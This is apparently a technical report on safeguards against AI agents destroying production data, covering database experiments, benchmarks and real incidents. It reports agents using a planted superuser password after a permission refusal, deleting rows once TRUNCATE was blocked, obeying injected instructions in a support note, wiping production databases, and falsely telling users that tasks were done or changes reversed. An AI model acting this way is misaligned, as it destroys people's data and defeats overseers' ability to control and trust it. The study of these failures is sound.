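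The table is more useful for showing how each control fails. The denylist failed to block a change that shrank a column's data type, because the statement's wording doesn't mark it as destructive, but least privilege stopped it. Least privilege didn't stop a DROP run with somebody else's administrator login, because it restricts only the agent's own account. The denylist blocked that DROP because it checks the statement regardless of who sends it. There is therefore a case for using both, though the combination still failed to prevent twelve losses, half of which were ordinary deletions of many rows.

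The perfect score for backups mostly confirms that the vendors' instructions work, since the backups were fresh and no new orders had come in. Repeating the recoveries after ten minutes gave the same result.

### Live agents on nine products

Because scripts can't show which mistakes an agent would make, the other part of the study used small open-weight models. They worked on PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite, ClickHouse and Cassandra, and on four products that don't use SQL-style tables: MongoDB (documents), Valkey (values stored under keys), Kafka (streams of messages) and OpenSearch (search indexes). In each of the 9,468 trials, the agent could run statements, list the tables or their equivalents, and write a final report. It had no shell and at most 15 turns.

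The main comparison used twelve tasks, four of which were harmless, such as marking one order as shipped. The other eight could easily lead to a mistake that the user's request didn't mention. In one, the user says the disk is 95% full and asks the agent to free space. In another, the user lists the five tables the application uses and asks the agent to remove everything else. Each task had three wordings, and four models attempted every wording three times, which gives 432 trials for each product and login.

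In one task resembling the Replit incident, the user declared a code freeze and asked only how many orders customers had cancelled. No data changed in any of the 612 trials. This is somewhat reassuring, but counting orders gives an agent little reason to write to the database, whereas Replit's agent was building an app.

The next table gives the number of trials, out of 432, that ended with permanent loss. "Original rows" leaves out trials in which the only loss was from a backup copy of the orders table.

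| Product | Any marked rows, default | Any marked rows, least privilege | Original rows, default | Original rows, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| ClickHouse | 17 of 431 | 16 | 17 of 431 | 15 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cassandra | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Valkey | 57 | 1 | 48 | 0 |
| Kafka | 49 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
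| SQLite | 67 | No accounts | 27 | No accounts |

Agents with the default login destroyed marked rows in 62 Cassandra trials, more than on PostgreSQL, but Cassandra's loss count is zero because its automatic snapshots restored all the rows. ClickHouse's built-in undo reduced the number of trials with lost rows from 68 to 17. Kaya and colleagues added this recovery test after seeing their first results, and they ran it seconds after each mistake. A company that noticed the mistake the next morning could still restore data from Cassandra's snapshots, but it could no longer recover tables dropped in ClickHouse.

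### When the lost table is a backup

With the default login, 392 of 3,887 trials (10.1%) ended in permanent loss. In 215 of those trials, the agent destroyed marked rows only in `orders_backup`, the copy of the orders table kept beside the original.

Most of these, 154, come from the task that asks the agent to remove every table not on the list. The list doesn't include `orders_backup`, so an agent that drops it has done what the user asked, and it is debatable whether that is the agent's mistake. The other 61 come from the task about the full disk.

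If only original rows count, the overall loss rate falls from 10.1% to 4.6%, and least privilege shows no benefit on PostgreSQL, which lost data in 21 trials with either login. Least privilege did cut PostgreSQL's losses from 59 trials to 22 when all marked rows are counted, but nearly everything it saved was the backup copy.

Neither count is obviously the right one. A company that keeps its only backup in that table would care a great deal about losing it. But someone who reads that least privilege prevents most losses will probably assume that it protects customers' orders, which it didn't do on PostgreSQL. The count of original rows is also less formal, because the researchers added it in the last days of October after reviewing their results.

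### Least privilege where deletes stay allowed

On Valkey and Kafka, least privilege prevented all loss of original rows. On the six other products that have accounts, the number of trials that lost original rows fell from 88 to 80. The effect depended on which commands the restricted login could still run.

Most of the damage on Valkey came from two commands, FLUSHDB and FLUSHALL, which empty one database or all of them. Applications rarely need either command, so a restricted login can exclude them. On Kafka, agents mostly deleted messages or whole topics (named streams of messages), which the restricted login did not allow. But the restricted PostgreSQL login still allowed deleting and updating rows, as the vendor's guidance recommends for applications, and agents caused their damage through those permissions.

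In the trials with the full disk, an agent looking for space would try to empty a large table with TRUNCATE, or to drop it, and the server would refuse. In 6 of 36 such trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, the agent then removed rows from the same table with DELETE. These agents were using another available command to finish their job after the first had failed, and nothing suggests that they were trying to defeat a security rule.

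Some of the remaining losses were the result of an attack. One task included a customer-support note with planted instructions to delete all cancelled orders, and agents that read the note often obeyed. This accounts for 11 of the 21 PostgreSQL trials. Leaving that task out doesn't rescue least privilege, however:

| Product | Original rows lost, default | Original rows lost, least privilege |
|---|---|---|
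| PostgreSQL | 10 | 10 |
| MySQL | 21 | 19 |
| OpenSearch | 8 | 8 |
| ClickHouse | 8 | 5 |

The Valkey result depends partly on where production was stored. It was in database 0, where every connection starts, and in 23 trials an agent that meant to empty staging ran FLUSHDB without switching databases first. If production had been in any other database, those losses would not have happened, and least privilege would have prevented fewer losses. On the other eight products, no agent permanently lost marked production rows in the two staging-cleanup tasks. Kafka's zero is also partly luck, because in two of its 14 default trials the agent did the damage with a kind of write that the restricted login also allows.

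The same pattern appeared in another 2,916 trials on three related products. With least privilege, the number of trials that lost original rows fell from 54 to 1 on Redis, a close relative of Valkey. It stayed at 14 on Elasticsearch, which resembles OpenSearch, and rose from 36 to 39 on MariaDB.

All this evidence comes from a setup in which the agent gets an ordinary application's permissions, so we can infer little from it about narrower logins. The shop's `prod_reader` role can't delete anything in production, so an agent using it would have failed at the DELETE as well as the TRUNCATE. The result suggests checking which commands a task doesn't need, including row deletes, before copying the vendor's standard role.

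The restricted login reduced success on the harmless tasks only slightly. The success rate stayed at 94% on PostgreSQL, and Cassandra had the largest drop, at nine percentage points. The login does block any task that needs a structural change, as intended.

### A planted administrator login

Kaya and colleagues also left a superuser's name and password in a table of application settings that an agent with the restricted login could read. They designed one task to test whether an agent would use these credentials: it had to remove a staging table but lacked the right to do so.

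In 288 trials of that task on the eight main products that have accounts, no agent ever saw the password, so the planned test had nothing to measure. In 127 of them, the agent guessed at other accounts, such as "admin" and "root", but every guess failed.

The behaviour turned up in the other tasks instead. Across all 4,032 least-privilege trials in the main set:

| What happened | Trials |
|---|---|
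| The agent queried the settings table | 384 |
| The password appeared in a result | 106 |
| The agent used it successfully | 24 |

Eighteen of the 24 were in a task where the user asked for a new currency column on the production orders table. The server rejected the change because the restricted login couldn't alter the table's structure. The agent then looked through the other tables, found the password and made the change as superuser, though nobody had given it that authority. Two other trials ended in permanent loss, one when an agent dropped a whole MongoDB database and the other when an agent deleted the backup copy on OpenSearch.

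This resembles the PocketOS incident, in which an agent that lacked access found a stronger credential and used it. The rate varied a lot between models. Qwen3.5-9B used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. Ministral-3-8B saw it twice and didn't use it, and Granite-4.1-8B never saw it. The researchers counted these uses after the main analysis. The test put the password in an easily readable table, so it probably overstates the risk for a company that stores its secrets properly. Still, a restricted login offers little protection if the agent can find one with more access, and a refusal seems to prompt the agent to look.

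### How much the numbers can bear

The 432 trials behind each figure are 36 task wordings run twelve times each. They provide less evidence than 432 independent trials would, because repeats with the same model gave the same result on permanent loss in about 95% of cases. Counting every trial as independent makes the fall in PostgreSQL's losses from 59 to 22 highly significant. Counting each wording once leaves only the improvements on Valkey and Kafka significant, and counting each of the twelve tasks once leaves none. The explanation of what least privilege does and doesn't block is therefore better supported than the size of its effect on any one product.

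Four of the seven preregistered hypotheses failed. For example, the outcomes of the scripted mistakes differed between products far less often than the researchers had expected. Two of the three that passed were that least privilege does better on structural changes, which is nearly circular, and that backups work. The third was that attempted damage varies more between products than between models. It passed on the original measure, which counted deletions and updates the user had asked for, but the result became inconclusive when the researchers corrected for this.

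The choice of model affected actual loss about as much as the choice of product. With the default login, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% of trials for Granite to 16.8% for Gemma. Granite may have lost less partly because it was less able to complete a destructive cleanup, not because it was more careful. It was also the weakest of the four models at ordinary MySQL tasks.

That doesn't hold for Valkey and Kafka. None of the four models in the main comparison completed even half of the harmless tasks on them, yet agents destroyed marked rows about as often as on PostgreSQL. An agent can run a one-word command like Valkey's FLUSHDB without understanding the data.

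The researchers build a database tool, LibreDB Studio, and their team also sells a commercial product. Their tool for agents relies on the database to enforce read-only access, so they had an interest in finding that permissions work better than denylists. They disclosed this in advance, and their main finding about least privilege is lukewarm, so bias in that direction is less of a concern. A bigger weakness is that no person independently checked the scoring program. The researchers had planned such an audit but decided they had not documented it well enough to report. Their own reviews found several errors in the secondary counts, but few that affected the main outcome.

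Perhaps the most important limitation is that all six models were small enough to run on one laptop. Five have between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the sixth has 35 billion but uses only about 3 billion at a time. The largest lost data about as often as the smaller related models, but this range of sizes is narrow. Any companies that give models access to their production databases mostly use much stronger ones.

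### Frontier models on 106 PostgreSQL faults

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger systems on harder tasks. It contains 106 faults in running PostgreSQL databases with realistic traffic. The agent has to find the cause of each fault among thousands of measurements and logs, then repair it without breaking safety rules. Six of the eight automated systems were foundation models, and the other two were specialised database agents built on GPT-5.5. Each system attempted every fault once, for 848 runs.

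| Result | All automated runs |
|---|---|
| Found the cause | 32.7% |
| Fixed the fault | 19.6% |
| Fixed it safely ("Safe Pass") | 12.4% |

The best automated system reached a Safe Pass on 19 of the 106 faults (17.9%), compared with 99 (93.4%) for the reference human database administrator. The automated rate fell from 19.6% on easy faults to 7.6% on hard ones.

If every Safe Pass is also a successful fix, as the names suggest, then more than a third of the successful fixes broke a safety rule. A company that checked only whether the database was working again would have counted these as good repairs. Models released since GPT-5.5 may well do better, but *DiagDBench* (November 2026), a benchmark with 454 expert-annotated test cases on two database products, also reports persistent limits on what database agents can do.

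DBA-Bench doesn't compare logins, denylists or backups, so it can't confirm that least privilege has little effect on PostgreSQL or that backups have a large effect. The two studies also aren't fully independent, because Kaya and colleagues based some of their scripted mistakes on the kinds of violation that DBA-Bench defines.

The studies do agree that completing a database task and doing it safely are separate abilities. The small models used a stolen password to make requested schema changes, and the frontier systems made repairs that worked but broke the rules. As of July 2026, using a stronger model evidently hadn't removed the problem.

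## Can any control tell production from test?

An agent that cleans up the wrong database may not break any rule that a control can check. The statement is valid and the account has permission to run it, so the only error is the target. Signing in with a stolen password, by contrast, breaks a rule that a company can build a control around.

Neither least privilege nor a denylist stopped the staging cleanup that Kaya and colleagues ran against production, because in every set-up the same login reached both environments and the server had no basis for treating them differently.

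### GitLab's deletion in 2017

People make the same mistake without an agent. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted production data by emptying a folder on the wrong server. GitLab.com ran on a primary database server, with a copy on a secondary. Heavy load had broken the copying, and to restart it the engineers had to empty the secondary's data folder. The copying program then hung with no indication of why. At about 23:30 an engineer suspected that leftover files were the cause and went to empty the folder again, but did so on the primary by mistake. The engineer noticed and stopped within a second or two, but about 300 GB had already been deleted.

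The two servers, db1.cluster.gitlab.com and db2.cluster.gitlab.com, both belonged to production. The mistake still resembled confusing production with staging, because the command was right for one machine and disastrous on the other, and the engineer had good reason to have access to both.

The daily backups did not exist because the backup program was too old for the database and had been failing. The mail system had rejected its error messages. GitLab recovered from a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take about six hours earlier to refresh staging. Copying it back took around 18 hours because staging ran on cheap, slow disks. GitLab lost everything written to the database after the snapshot, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

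Most of GitLab's planned fixes concerned backups. To prevent another mix-up, it planned to make its servers' command prompts distinguish hosts and environments more clearly. It chose not to block particular commands, because a safer delete command would prevent one accident but leave many other ways to lose data. That is a fair objection to denylists. But a clearer prompt helps only if the engineer looks at it, and this engineer was several hours into an emergency.

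### The Opus 5 wipe in July 2026

The more recent case involves Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, and Prisma's tool for managing a database's structure. The Prisma command `migrate diff` lists the differences between two descriptions of a database. If one of them is the project's folder of past migrations, Prisma runs those migrations in a shadow database to see what they produce. Prisma's *About the shadow database* describes this database as temporary. Prisma usually creates and deletes it automatically, but Madden explains that hosting companies often don't permit that, so the user has to supply the address of a database to use instead. Prisma then wipes whatever database is at that address, without asking for confirmation.

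The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the accident to 28 July. According to Antipov, who retells the developer's Reddit post, the developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website. They had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live Supabase database and let it run commands and repair the structure and content on its own. The agent ran `migrate diff` and gave the production database's address as the shadow database. Prisma then wiped production and began rebuilding it from an outdated migrations folder.

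It is unclear why the agent picked that address. The command needed one, and production may have been the only database the agent could log in to.

The reset hit all 22 tables, which held nearly 130 entries about tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and the site's users, reviews and likes. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared altogether because the old migrations had never included them. The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups restored only part of the data. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest from other sources, which was possible partly because the site was small.

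The developer wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 had worked on the same project without wiping anything. That is weak evidence that Opus 5 is more careless, since the earlier models' tasks may never have required this command.

Others have made the same mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, on Railway's forum, azarapersi reports running the command against a business's live database. No tables remained, there were no backups, and Railway's automated reply said it could not restore the data. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, yousefnijim describes the same error on a database with 37 tables. Neither post mentions an agent, but Claude Code made the mistake at Wisp, which makes blogging software. Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* says the command "sounds like a read operation".

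Prisma has called `migrate diff` "a read-only command". It only reads the two descriptions it compares, but it writes to the shadow database. A person or a classifier could easily approve the command because of its name. Prisma has a safety check that refuses some destructive commands from an agent until a person consents, and Prisma (2026) extended it to another command eleven days before the accident. But such a check covers only the commands that somebody thought to list, and a command known as read-only is easy to leave out.

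### Five controls and three mistakes

The table shows whether each control would have stopped the shop's cleanup, GitLab's deletion and the Opus 5 wipe. The entries are inferred from how each mistake happened, not from tests.

| Control | The shop | GitLab | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate logins and networks | Yes | Probably not, because the repair involved both servers | Yes |
| Connection settings the agent can't edit | No, the file was already wrong | No, the engineer chose the machine directly | No, the address was in the command |
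| A check that asks the server what it is | Yes | Yes, if the deletion script included it | Only if Prisma ran the check |
| Labels in names and prompts | If the agent noticed | If the engineer noticed | If the agent noticed |
| An approval request showing the real target | If the user read it | If a colleague read it | Only if the harness knew what Prisma does to a shadow database |

Separate logins work because they keep an agent's mistakes from reaching production data. If the Opus 5 agent had held only a login for a test database, the same error would have wiped test data. With a read-only login for production, Prisma's attempt to drop the tables would have failed. In the control version of Wang and colleagues' Replit replication, which gave the project's tests their own database, the production rows survived all 15 sessions. That result was close to certain in advance because the tests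 could no longer reach those rows, but that certainty makes separation attractive.

A separate network adds protection if a login leaks. An agent that finds a production password, much as the agent at PocketOS found a token, can't use it from a machine that has no route to the production server. The shop would first have to move staging to a separate server.

The agent can then no longer repair the live site, as the developer wanted, so someone or something else has to apply the change. In July, Madden announced a forthcoming Prisma service that would run migrations on an agent's behalf, so the agent would never hold the database password. The service could also test a migration on a duplicate of production. This would limit what an agent can do to production, but an agent that can request migrations for both environments could still name the wrong one.

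Locking the settings file is useful because it stops an agent from changing the address to get past an error. But it wouldn't have helped in the shop, where the developer had already pointed the file at production. Preventing the Opus 5 error would require stopping the agent from reading the production address and password, not just from editing them.

### Asking the server

A server can hold a record of which environment it is. The shop could create a table called `environment` in each database, with a single row containing "production" or "staging". Before a destructive statement, the harness would run this query over the connection that the statement is about to use:

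```
SELECT name FROM environment;
```

Each database could hold a table that names its environment. Before running a command, a control would query that table and continue only if the value was "staging". It would refuse if the table was missing. The agent shouldn't be responsible for running the query, because an agent that has already concluded it is in staging has no reason to run it.

The record can become wrong when somebody copies a database. GitLab refilled staging from production every 24 hours, so staging would have received a row reading "production", and the check would have blocked legitimate cleanups. The reverse is more dangerous, because when GitLab rebuilt production from the staging copy, production would have received a row reading "staging", and the check would have permitted deletions on the live site. Rewriting the row as a step in every copy would fix this. GitLab's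 copying procedure already included a similar step, which removed the webhooks (automatic messages to other services) so that staging couldn't send them by accident.

An even simpler check would probably have prevented GitLab's own mistake. A script that refused to empty the data folder of a running database would have stopped on the primary, but it would have run on the secondary, where the data was gone and no database could have been running from that folder.

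The Opus 5 case is harder, because only `migrate diff` was visible to the harness. Prisma sent the destructive statements itself, so the check would have to be inside Prisma. Prisma could, for example, refuse to wipe a shadow database that contains customers' data, since a disposable database shouldn't hold any.

Prisma 8 works out migrations without connecting to any database, so there is no shadow database to choose wrongly. It also stores a marker in each database recording the version of its structure, and runs a migration only if the marker matches the version the migration was written for. Madden writes that this stops a migration when the settings file or address is wrong. It often will, because staging usually gets changes before production does, so their markers differ. But if both databases are at the same version, as they may well be just after a release, a migration meant for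 staging will also run on production. The marker also doesn't stop a DELETE that an agent sends directly.

### Labels and approval requests

Labelling databases doesn't seem to reliably stop agents from deleting production data. Kaya and colleagues told agents in the system prompt that production was in database 0, where connections start, and staging was in database 1. Some agents on Valkey still emptied production because they hadn't switched databases. When asked to delete certain staging customers, a supposedly harmless task, agents deleted production customers instead in 24 of 72 trials. The small models in the study used Valkey badly in general, so stronger ones would probably do better.

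In the Replit replication, the project's README stated that the test and production systems shared a database. Agents ran the tests anyway, though some may not have opened the file. If Wisp quotes its command exactly, the command took the address from a variable named `$PROD`, which labelled it as production.

Defaults seem to matter more than labels. On the SQL products, Kaya and colleagues did not start the agent's session inside the production data, so a statement that left out the environment would have failed. On Valkey, such a statement reached production. A team that can't yet separate its logins can at least make every new connection open in staging, so that forgetting to switch would damage only test data.

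Approval requests also depend on attention, but they show a person the label just before the command runs. The target line in the shop's fuller approval request would have exposed the mistake. For `migrate diff`, even the full address wouldn't be enough, because the developer would have seen their own website's address in a command that appears to compare things. The request would have to state that Prisma was about to erase 22 tables there, and a harness can include that warning only if someone has programmed it to recognize how Prisma uses that option.

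Separation is therefore the better control wherever a task needs only one environment. It requires care once, when someone creates the logins, whereas labels and approval requests require care every time. Separation can still fail if someone later pastes a production login into the staging settings, so the server check remains useful as a backup.

Some jobs need both environments, such as refreshing staging with recent production data. For these, the shop could use two logins. `prod_reader` can read production but not change it, and `staging_owner` can't connect to production. If the agent swaps the two addresses, `staging_owner` fails to connect and the job stops before it overwrites anything.

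## What stops a deployment from outdated code or state?

Separate logins keep an agent out of production when its task belongs in staging, but they don't help when the task is to change production and the agent works from outdated code or information. The agent may release an old build (a packaged, ready-to-run version of the code), change servers using an old record of which ones exist, or act on notes or memories that are no longer true.

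### Knight Capital's eighth server

Outdated code caused expensive accidents well before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its servers was running old code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how this happened.

Knight was adding code to its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work.

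When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. That function should have stopped after filling an order, but a 2005 change had disabled its share counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders resulted in more than 4 million trades.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. During the incident, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This brought Power Peg back into use on those servers too and made the problem worse.

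Ten months earlier, a Knight trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from test data left over from a weekend drill. Knight fixed that system and added a checklist item, but it didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

### What a state file does

Terraform works from a written description of the cloud servers and other resources that should exist. It also keeps a state file, a record of the resources it manages and their identifiers at the cloud provider. Without this record, it couldn't tell its own resources from others in the same account. It compares the description with the record to decide what to do:

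| In the description? | In the state file? | What Terraform plans |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Create it |
| Yes | Yes | Leave it alone or update it |
| No | Yes | Delete it |
| No | No | Nothing |

The command `terraform plan` prints the resulting list of changes, and `terraform apply` makes them. `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state file.

Terraform can therefore do great damage while working correctly. If the state file is missing, Terraform builds a second copy of everything. If the file lists a different system from the one the user has in mind, `destroy` deletes the system listed in the file. Terraform normally checks with the cloud provider that the recorded resources still exist, but this doesn't show whether anyone wants to delete them.

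### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Both mistakes happened on the evening of 26 February 2026 at DataTalks.Club, a data-course provider. Its owner, Alexey Grigorev, gives his account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026). He was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. The agent advised keeping that site separate from the course platform, but he added it to the platform's Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

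Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one. Without that record of existing resources, Terraform planned to create them all again. In *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview about the incident, he said the plan contained about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, so it had already created some of the resources by the time he stopped it.

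Grigorev told the agent to delete only the new duplicates and to show him the list first. The agent began removing them through AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied an archive with the original state file from his old computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked the archive and overwritten the current state file.

The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as cleaner and simpler than deleting the duplicates through AWS's tool, and Grigorev let it run the command. This would have been reasonable if the state file had still listed only the duplicates. But the file now listed the production infrastructure, so Terraform deleted the course platform's database, network and servers.

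The deletion also removed the automated snapshots. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later. He had to buy a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. The recovered table of course answers alone held 1,943,200 rows.

The state file seems to have described production accurately, although Kaya and colleagues call it stale and it was older than the file it replaced. A check that the recorded resources existed would therefore have passed. The assumption that the file listed only duplicates had become outdated.

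### Eight-day-old notes

The incidents Al Hasan and Biswas collected include a near miss caused by old documentation. An agent relied on an eight-day-old CLAUDE.md file instead of examining the production code. It concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild features that already existed.

Al Hasan and Biswas label this "contextual forgetting", along with cases where an agent lost track of earlier instructions. The label fell from 16 of 99 failure labels in October 2025 to 7 of 179 in December. They suggest that models able to take in more text may explain the decline, but they can't confirm it. Such models can still act on an outdated file.

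Rapoport (2026), in *When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed*, tested this problem for Backslash Security, which sells security software for agents. Claude Code read a settings file, the file changed without notice, and the agent then received a routine job that depended on it. In one scenario, switching to another branch of the code changed the configured database from development to production, and the job included a cleanup script. Claude Sonnet 5 wiped the production data, a small text file standing in for a database, in 10 of 12 runs. Claude Opus 5 ran the script on production in 5 of 12 runs, though it then restored the file from version control.

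In another scenario, someone turned on the login requirement after the agent had read the settings. Both models still wrote production settings with the requirement turned off in 10 of 12 runs. Claude Code stops an agent from overwriting a file that has changed since the agent read it, but that check didn't apply here because the agent read one file and wrote another.

There is little evidence that agents release old builds. Rapoport mentions stories of agents putting old code into new releases but doesn't identify a specific case. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a related incident in which an agent changed a production service's settings against instructions, and the service failed to start. The agent then reported that it had reversed the change, but the change was still in place.

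The closest experiment tested changes to agents' tools rather than software releases. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task with a calendar, task-list or mail service, then changed how the service worked without telling the agents. For example, they renamed the calendar's `attendees` field to `guests`. The calendar still accepted requests with the old name but saved the event without participants.

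With complete documentation available, agents that had learned the old version succeeded in 26% to 49% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, compared with 88% to 100% for agents with no earlier experience. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the experienced agent told the user that the task was done. An agent that deployed an old build might well report success too if the deployment system returned no error. The experiment doesn't show how often that happens, and it included no Claude or GPT models.

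### Six gates

The table applies six possible gates to the three cases. Its answers are inferences from the details of each case, since nobody has rerun the cases with the gates in place.

| Gate | Knight Capital | DataTalks.Club | Eight-day-old notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| State lock and version number | No, there was no state file | No, the agent replaced the file directly | No |
| Refusal of an outdated saved plan | No | Only if someone had saved a plan before the swap | No |
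| Deletion protection | No, the harm came from trades | Yes, for the database | No, the agent planned to delete code |
| Match between reviewed and deployed code | Yes | No | No, the mistaken code could match |
| Gradual release with automatic rollback | Probably not | No, the data would still be gone | Perhaps, if logins failed on the first servers |
| Fresh read just before the change | Yes, if it covered all eight servers | Only if it checked what the state file listed | Yes |

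A state lock stops two Terraform runs from changing the same state at once. Terraform also gives each state file a serial number that increases with every change, so it can refuse to overwrite a newer file in shared storage with an older one. At DataTalks.Club, there was no second run to lock out, and unpacking an archive on a laptop bypasses the serial number check.

Shared storage would still have helped earlier, because the new laptop would have found the right state and Terraform wouldn't have created duplicates. Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage. Running `destroy` on that file would still delete production. He has also given the new website its own Terraform project.

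Terraform can save a plan and apply that exact plan later, but it rejects the plan if the state has changed since. If the agent had saved a plan to delete the duplicates, Terraform would have rejected it after the swap. Instead, the agent ran `destroy` directly, which makes a new plan from the current state. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

Deletion protection makes the cloud provider refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the setting off. Grigorev has enabled it in AWS and added a similar guard in Terraform. He points out that an explicit command can still remove both. An agent might remove them to get past a refusal, so its login shouldn't have permission to turn off deletion protection.

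A release system can check that deployed code matches reviewed code by computing a fingerprint of the reviewed build's contents and comparing it with the fingerprint of the build on each server. Knight's eighth server would have failed this comparison. The SEC concluded that even a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have averted the incident. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) applies the same principle to tests by tying each result to the exact build tested. If an agent then rebuilt the software from an old copy of the code, the earlier pass wouldn't count for the new build.

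A gradual release sends a new version to a few servers first, and automatic rollback restores the previous version if errors rise. Knight released its code in stages, but the trading programme that used the flag began only on 1 August, so the earlier stages had little chance of revealing the fault. Automatic rollback could have repeated the mistake that Knight's staff made by hand. Rollback is safe only if the old version can handle current inputs, and Knight's couldn't because the flag's meaning had changed. A better safeguard would have stopped the router when it sent out far more shares than customers had ordered. The SEC found that Knight had no control comparing orders leaving the router with those entering it.

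### A current state file and a deleted database

Suppose the shop manages its servers with Terraform and keeps the state file in shared storage. On Monday a colleague adds a returns database to the description and applies the change, which raises the state file's serial number to 42. On Tuesday a user asks an agent to add a web address, but the agent is working from Friday's copy of the description.

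```
State file (serial 42):  web server, orders database, returns database
Agent's description:     web server, orders database, web address
Saved plan:              1 to add (web address)
                         1 to destroy (returns database)
State when applied:      serial 42, so Terraform accepts the plan
```

The agent has the latest state file, no other run holds the lock, and nothing has changed since the agent saved the plan. But the agent's code is outdated and doesn't include the returns database, which is in the state file. Terraform therefore deletes the database when it adds the web address. The version check passes because it covers only the state file.

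Deletion protection at the cloud provider would prevent this, as would a deployment system that applies only the latest reviewed commit (a saved version of the code). Terraform's own deletion guard wouldn't, because it is a line in the protected database's description, and Friday's copy doesn't contain that database.

But the latest commit can be wrong too. If a colleague had removed the returns database from the description by mistake and the reviewer had missed it, every version would be current and Terraform would still delete the database. Jarmak makes a similar point about a system that rejects changes from agents whose assignment has passed to another agent. In that system, a current assignment gives a change only "the right to be evaluated, not a presumption of correctness". The shop could also require a person to approve any plan that deletes a database. A deletion should look suspicious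 to that person when the request was to add a web address.

### Reading again before the change

Rereading the current code or state before acting could have helped in all three cases. In the seven runs where Opus 5 didn't wipe the production data, it reread the settings file just before it would have run the script, saw that the file now pointed at production, and stopped.

In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) tested fresh reads on a larger scale. Agents repeated a task over six sessions, and the data silently changed after the third. For example, a friend's phone number might pass to someone else, and an agent that reused its stored payment address would send money to a stranger.

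| Method | Success after the change | Irreversible actions on the wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse stored answers | 18% | 143 |
| Start from scratch each time | 69% | 1 |
| Check the facts behind a stored answer, then reuse it | 71% | 1 |

The checks also made each success about a quarter cheaper than starting from scratch. The tasks involved everyday apps, not deployments, but the method suits deployments well because a script can run the checks without calling a model.

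A fresh read protects only against changes in the facts it covers. When Ren and Zhang's method stores the top item in a ranking, it may recheck only the first few items, so it can miss a lower item that has moved to first place. At DataTalks.Club, the useful check would have compared the names in the state file with the list of duplicates.

Leaving the read to the agent is risky. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, experienced agents searched the documentation before their first change in at most 6% of runs, and announcing the update barely helped. *STALE* (2026), a test of agents' memories, found that models can recognise that a memory is outdated and still not act on the new information. The deployment script or harness should therefore do the read and stop if the result has changed.

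The script can also look up a value when it needs it. In another of Rapoport's scenarios, someone replaced an access key after the agent had read it. Opus 5 wrote the old key into the deployment script in all 12 runs. In 8 of its 12 runs, Sonnet 5 instead had the script read the key from its file, so the script would always use the current one.

Checking again after the change catches mistakes that the first read missed. Xu and colleagues found that this worked but more than doubled the number of model calls. For a release, a script can do the check without any model calls by comparing the fingerprints on all eight servers.

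## Can access controls catch silent data errors?

Silent data errors are the hardest failures for an access gate to stop, because the agent has permission, the command succeeds and only the content is wrong. Comparing fingerprints can show that all eight servers run the reviewed code, but not whether that code charges customers the right price.

Silent data errors take several forms. A wrong write puts bad values into the database. A wrong query result doesn't change the data, but someone may order stock or report revenue based on it. An incomplete copy does little harm until somebody deletes the original. A false report of success can hide any of these errors from the person who would otherwise correct them.

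A gate that checks tool calls can't block a file change that happens without a write call. In *Agent Read tool silently zeroes out files in external repositories*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user describes files that became empty although the agent had made no call to write to them. Cursor replied that the cause was its own file cache, which could get out of sync with the disk. The user could restore the files from Git.

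### Placeholder files in Claude Cowork

Apple's iCloud can free space on a Mac by keeping a file's contents online and leaving a placeholder in the folder. A user reported on GitHub that Claude Cowork had destroyed documents stored this way while reorganising them. The agent copied the empty placeholders, then deleted the originals.

Reorganising files requires copying and deleting, so the agent was authorised to do both. Copying an empty file raises no error. Comparing each copy with its original would have found no difference, because both were empty.

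Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 both repeated this deletion in all three runs of Wang and colleagues' replication. Neither lost any files in the matched controls. In a longer series, GPT-5.6 Luna lost files in 28 of 30 runs. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not make the mistake. Sol and Sonnet 4.6 also failed to detect hazards that passed the user's own check, such as a placeholder with the right checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents).

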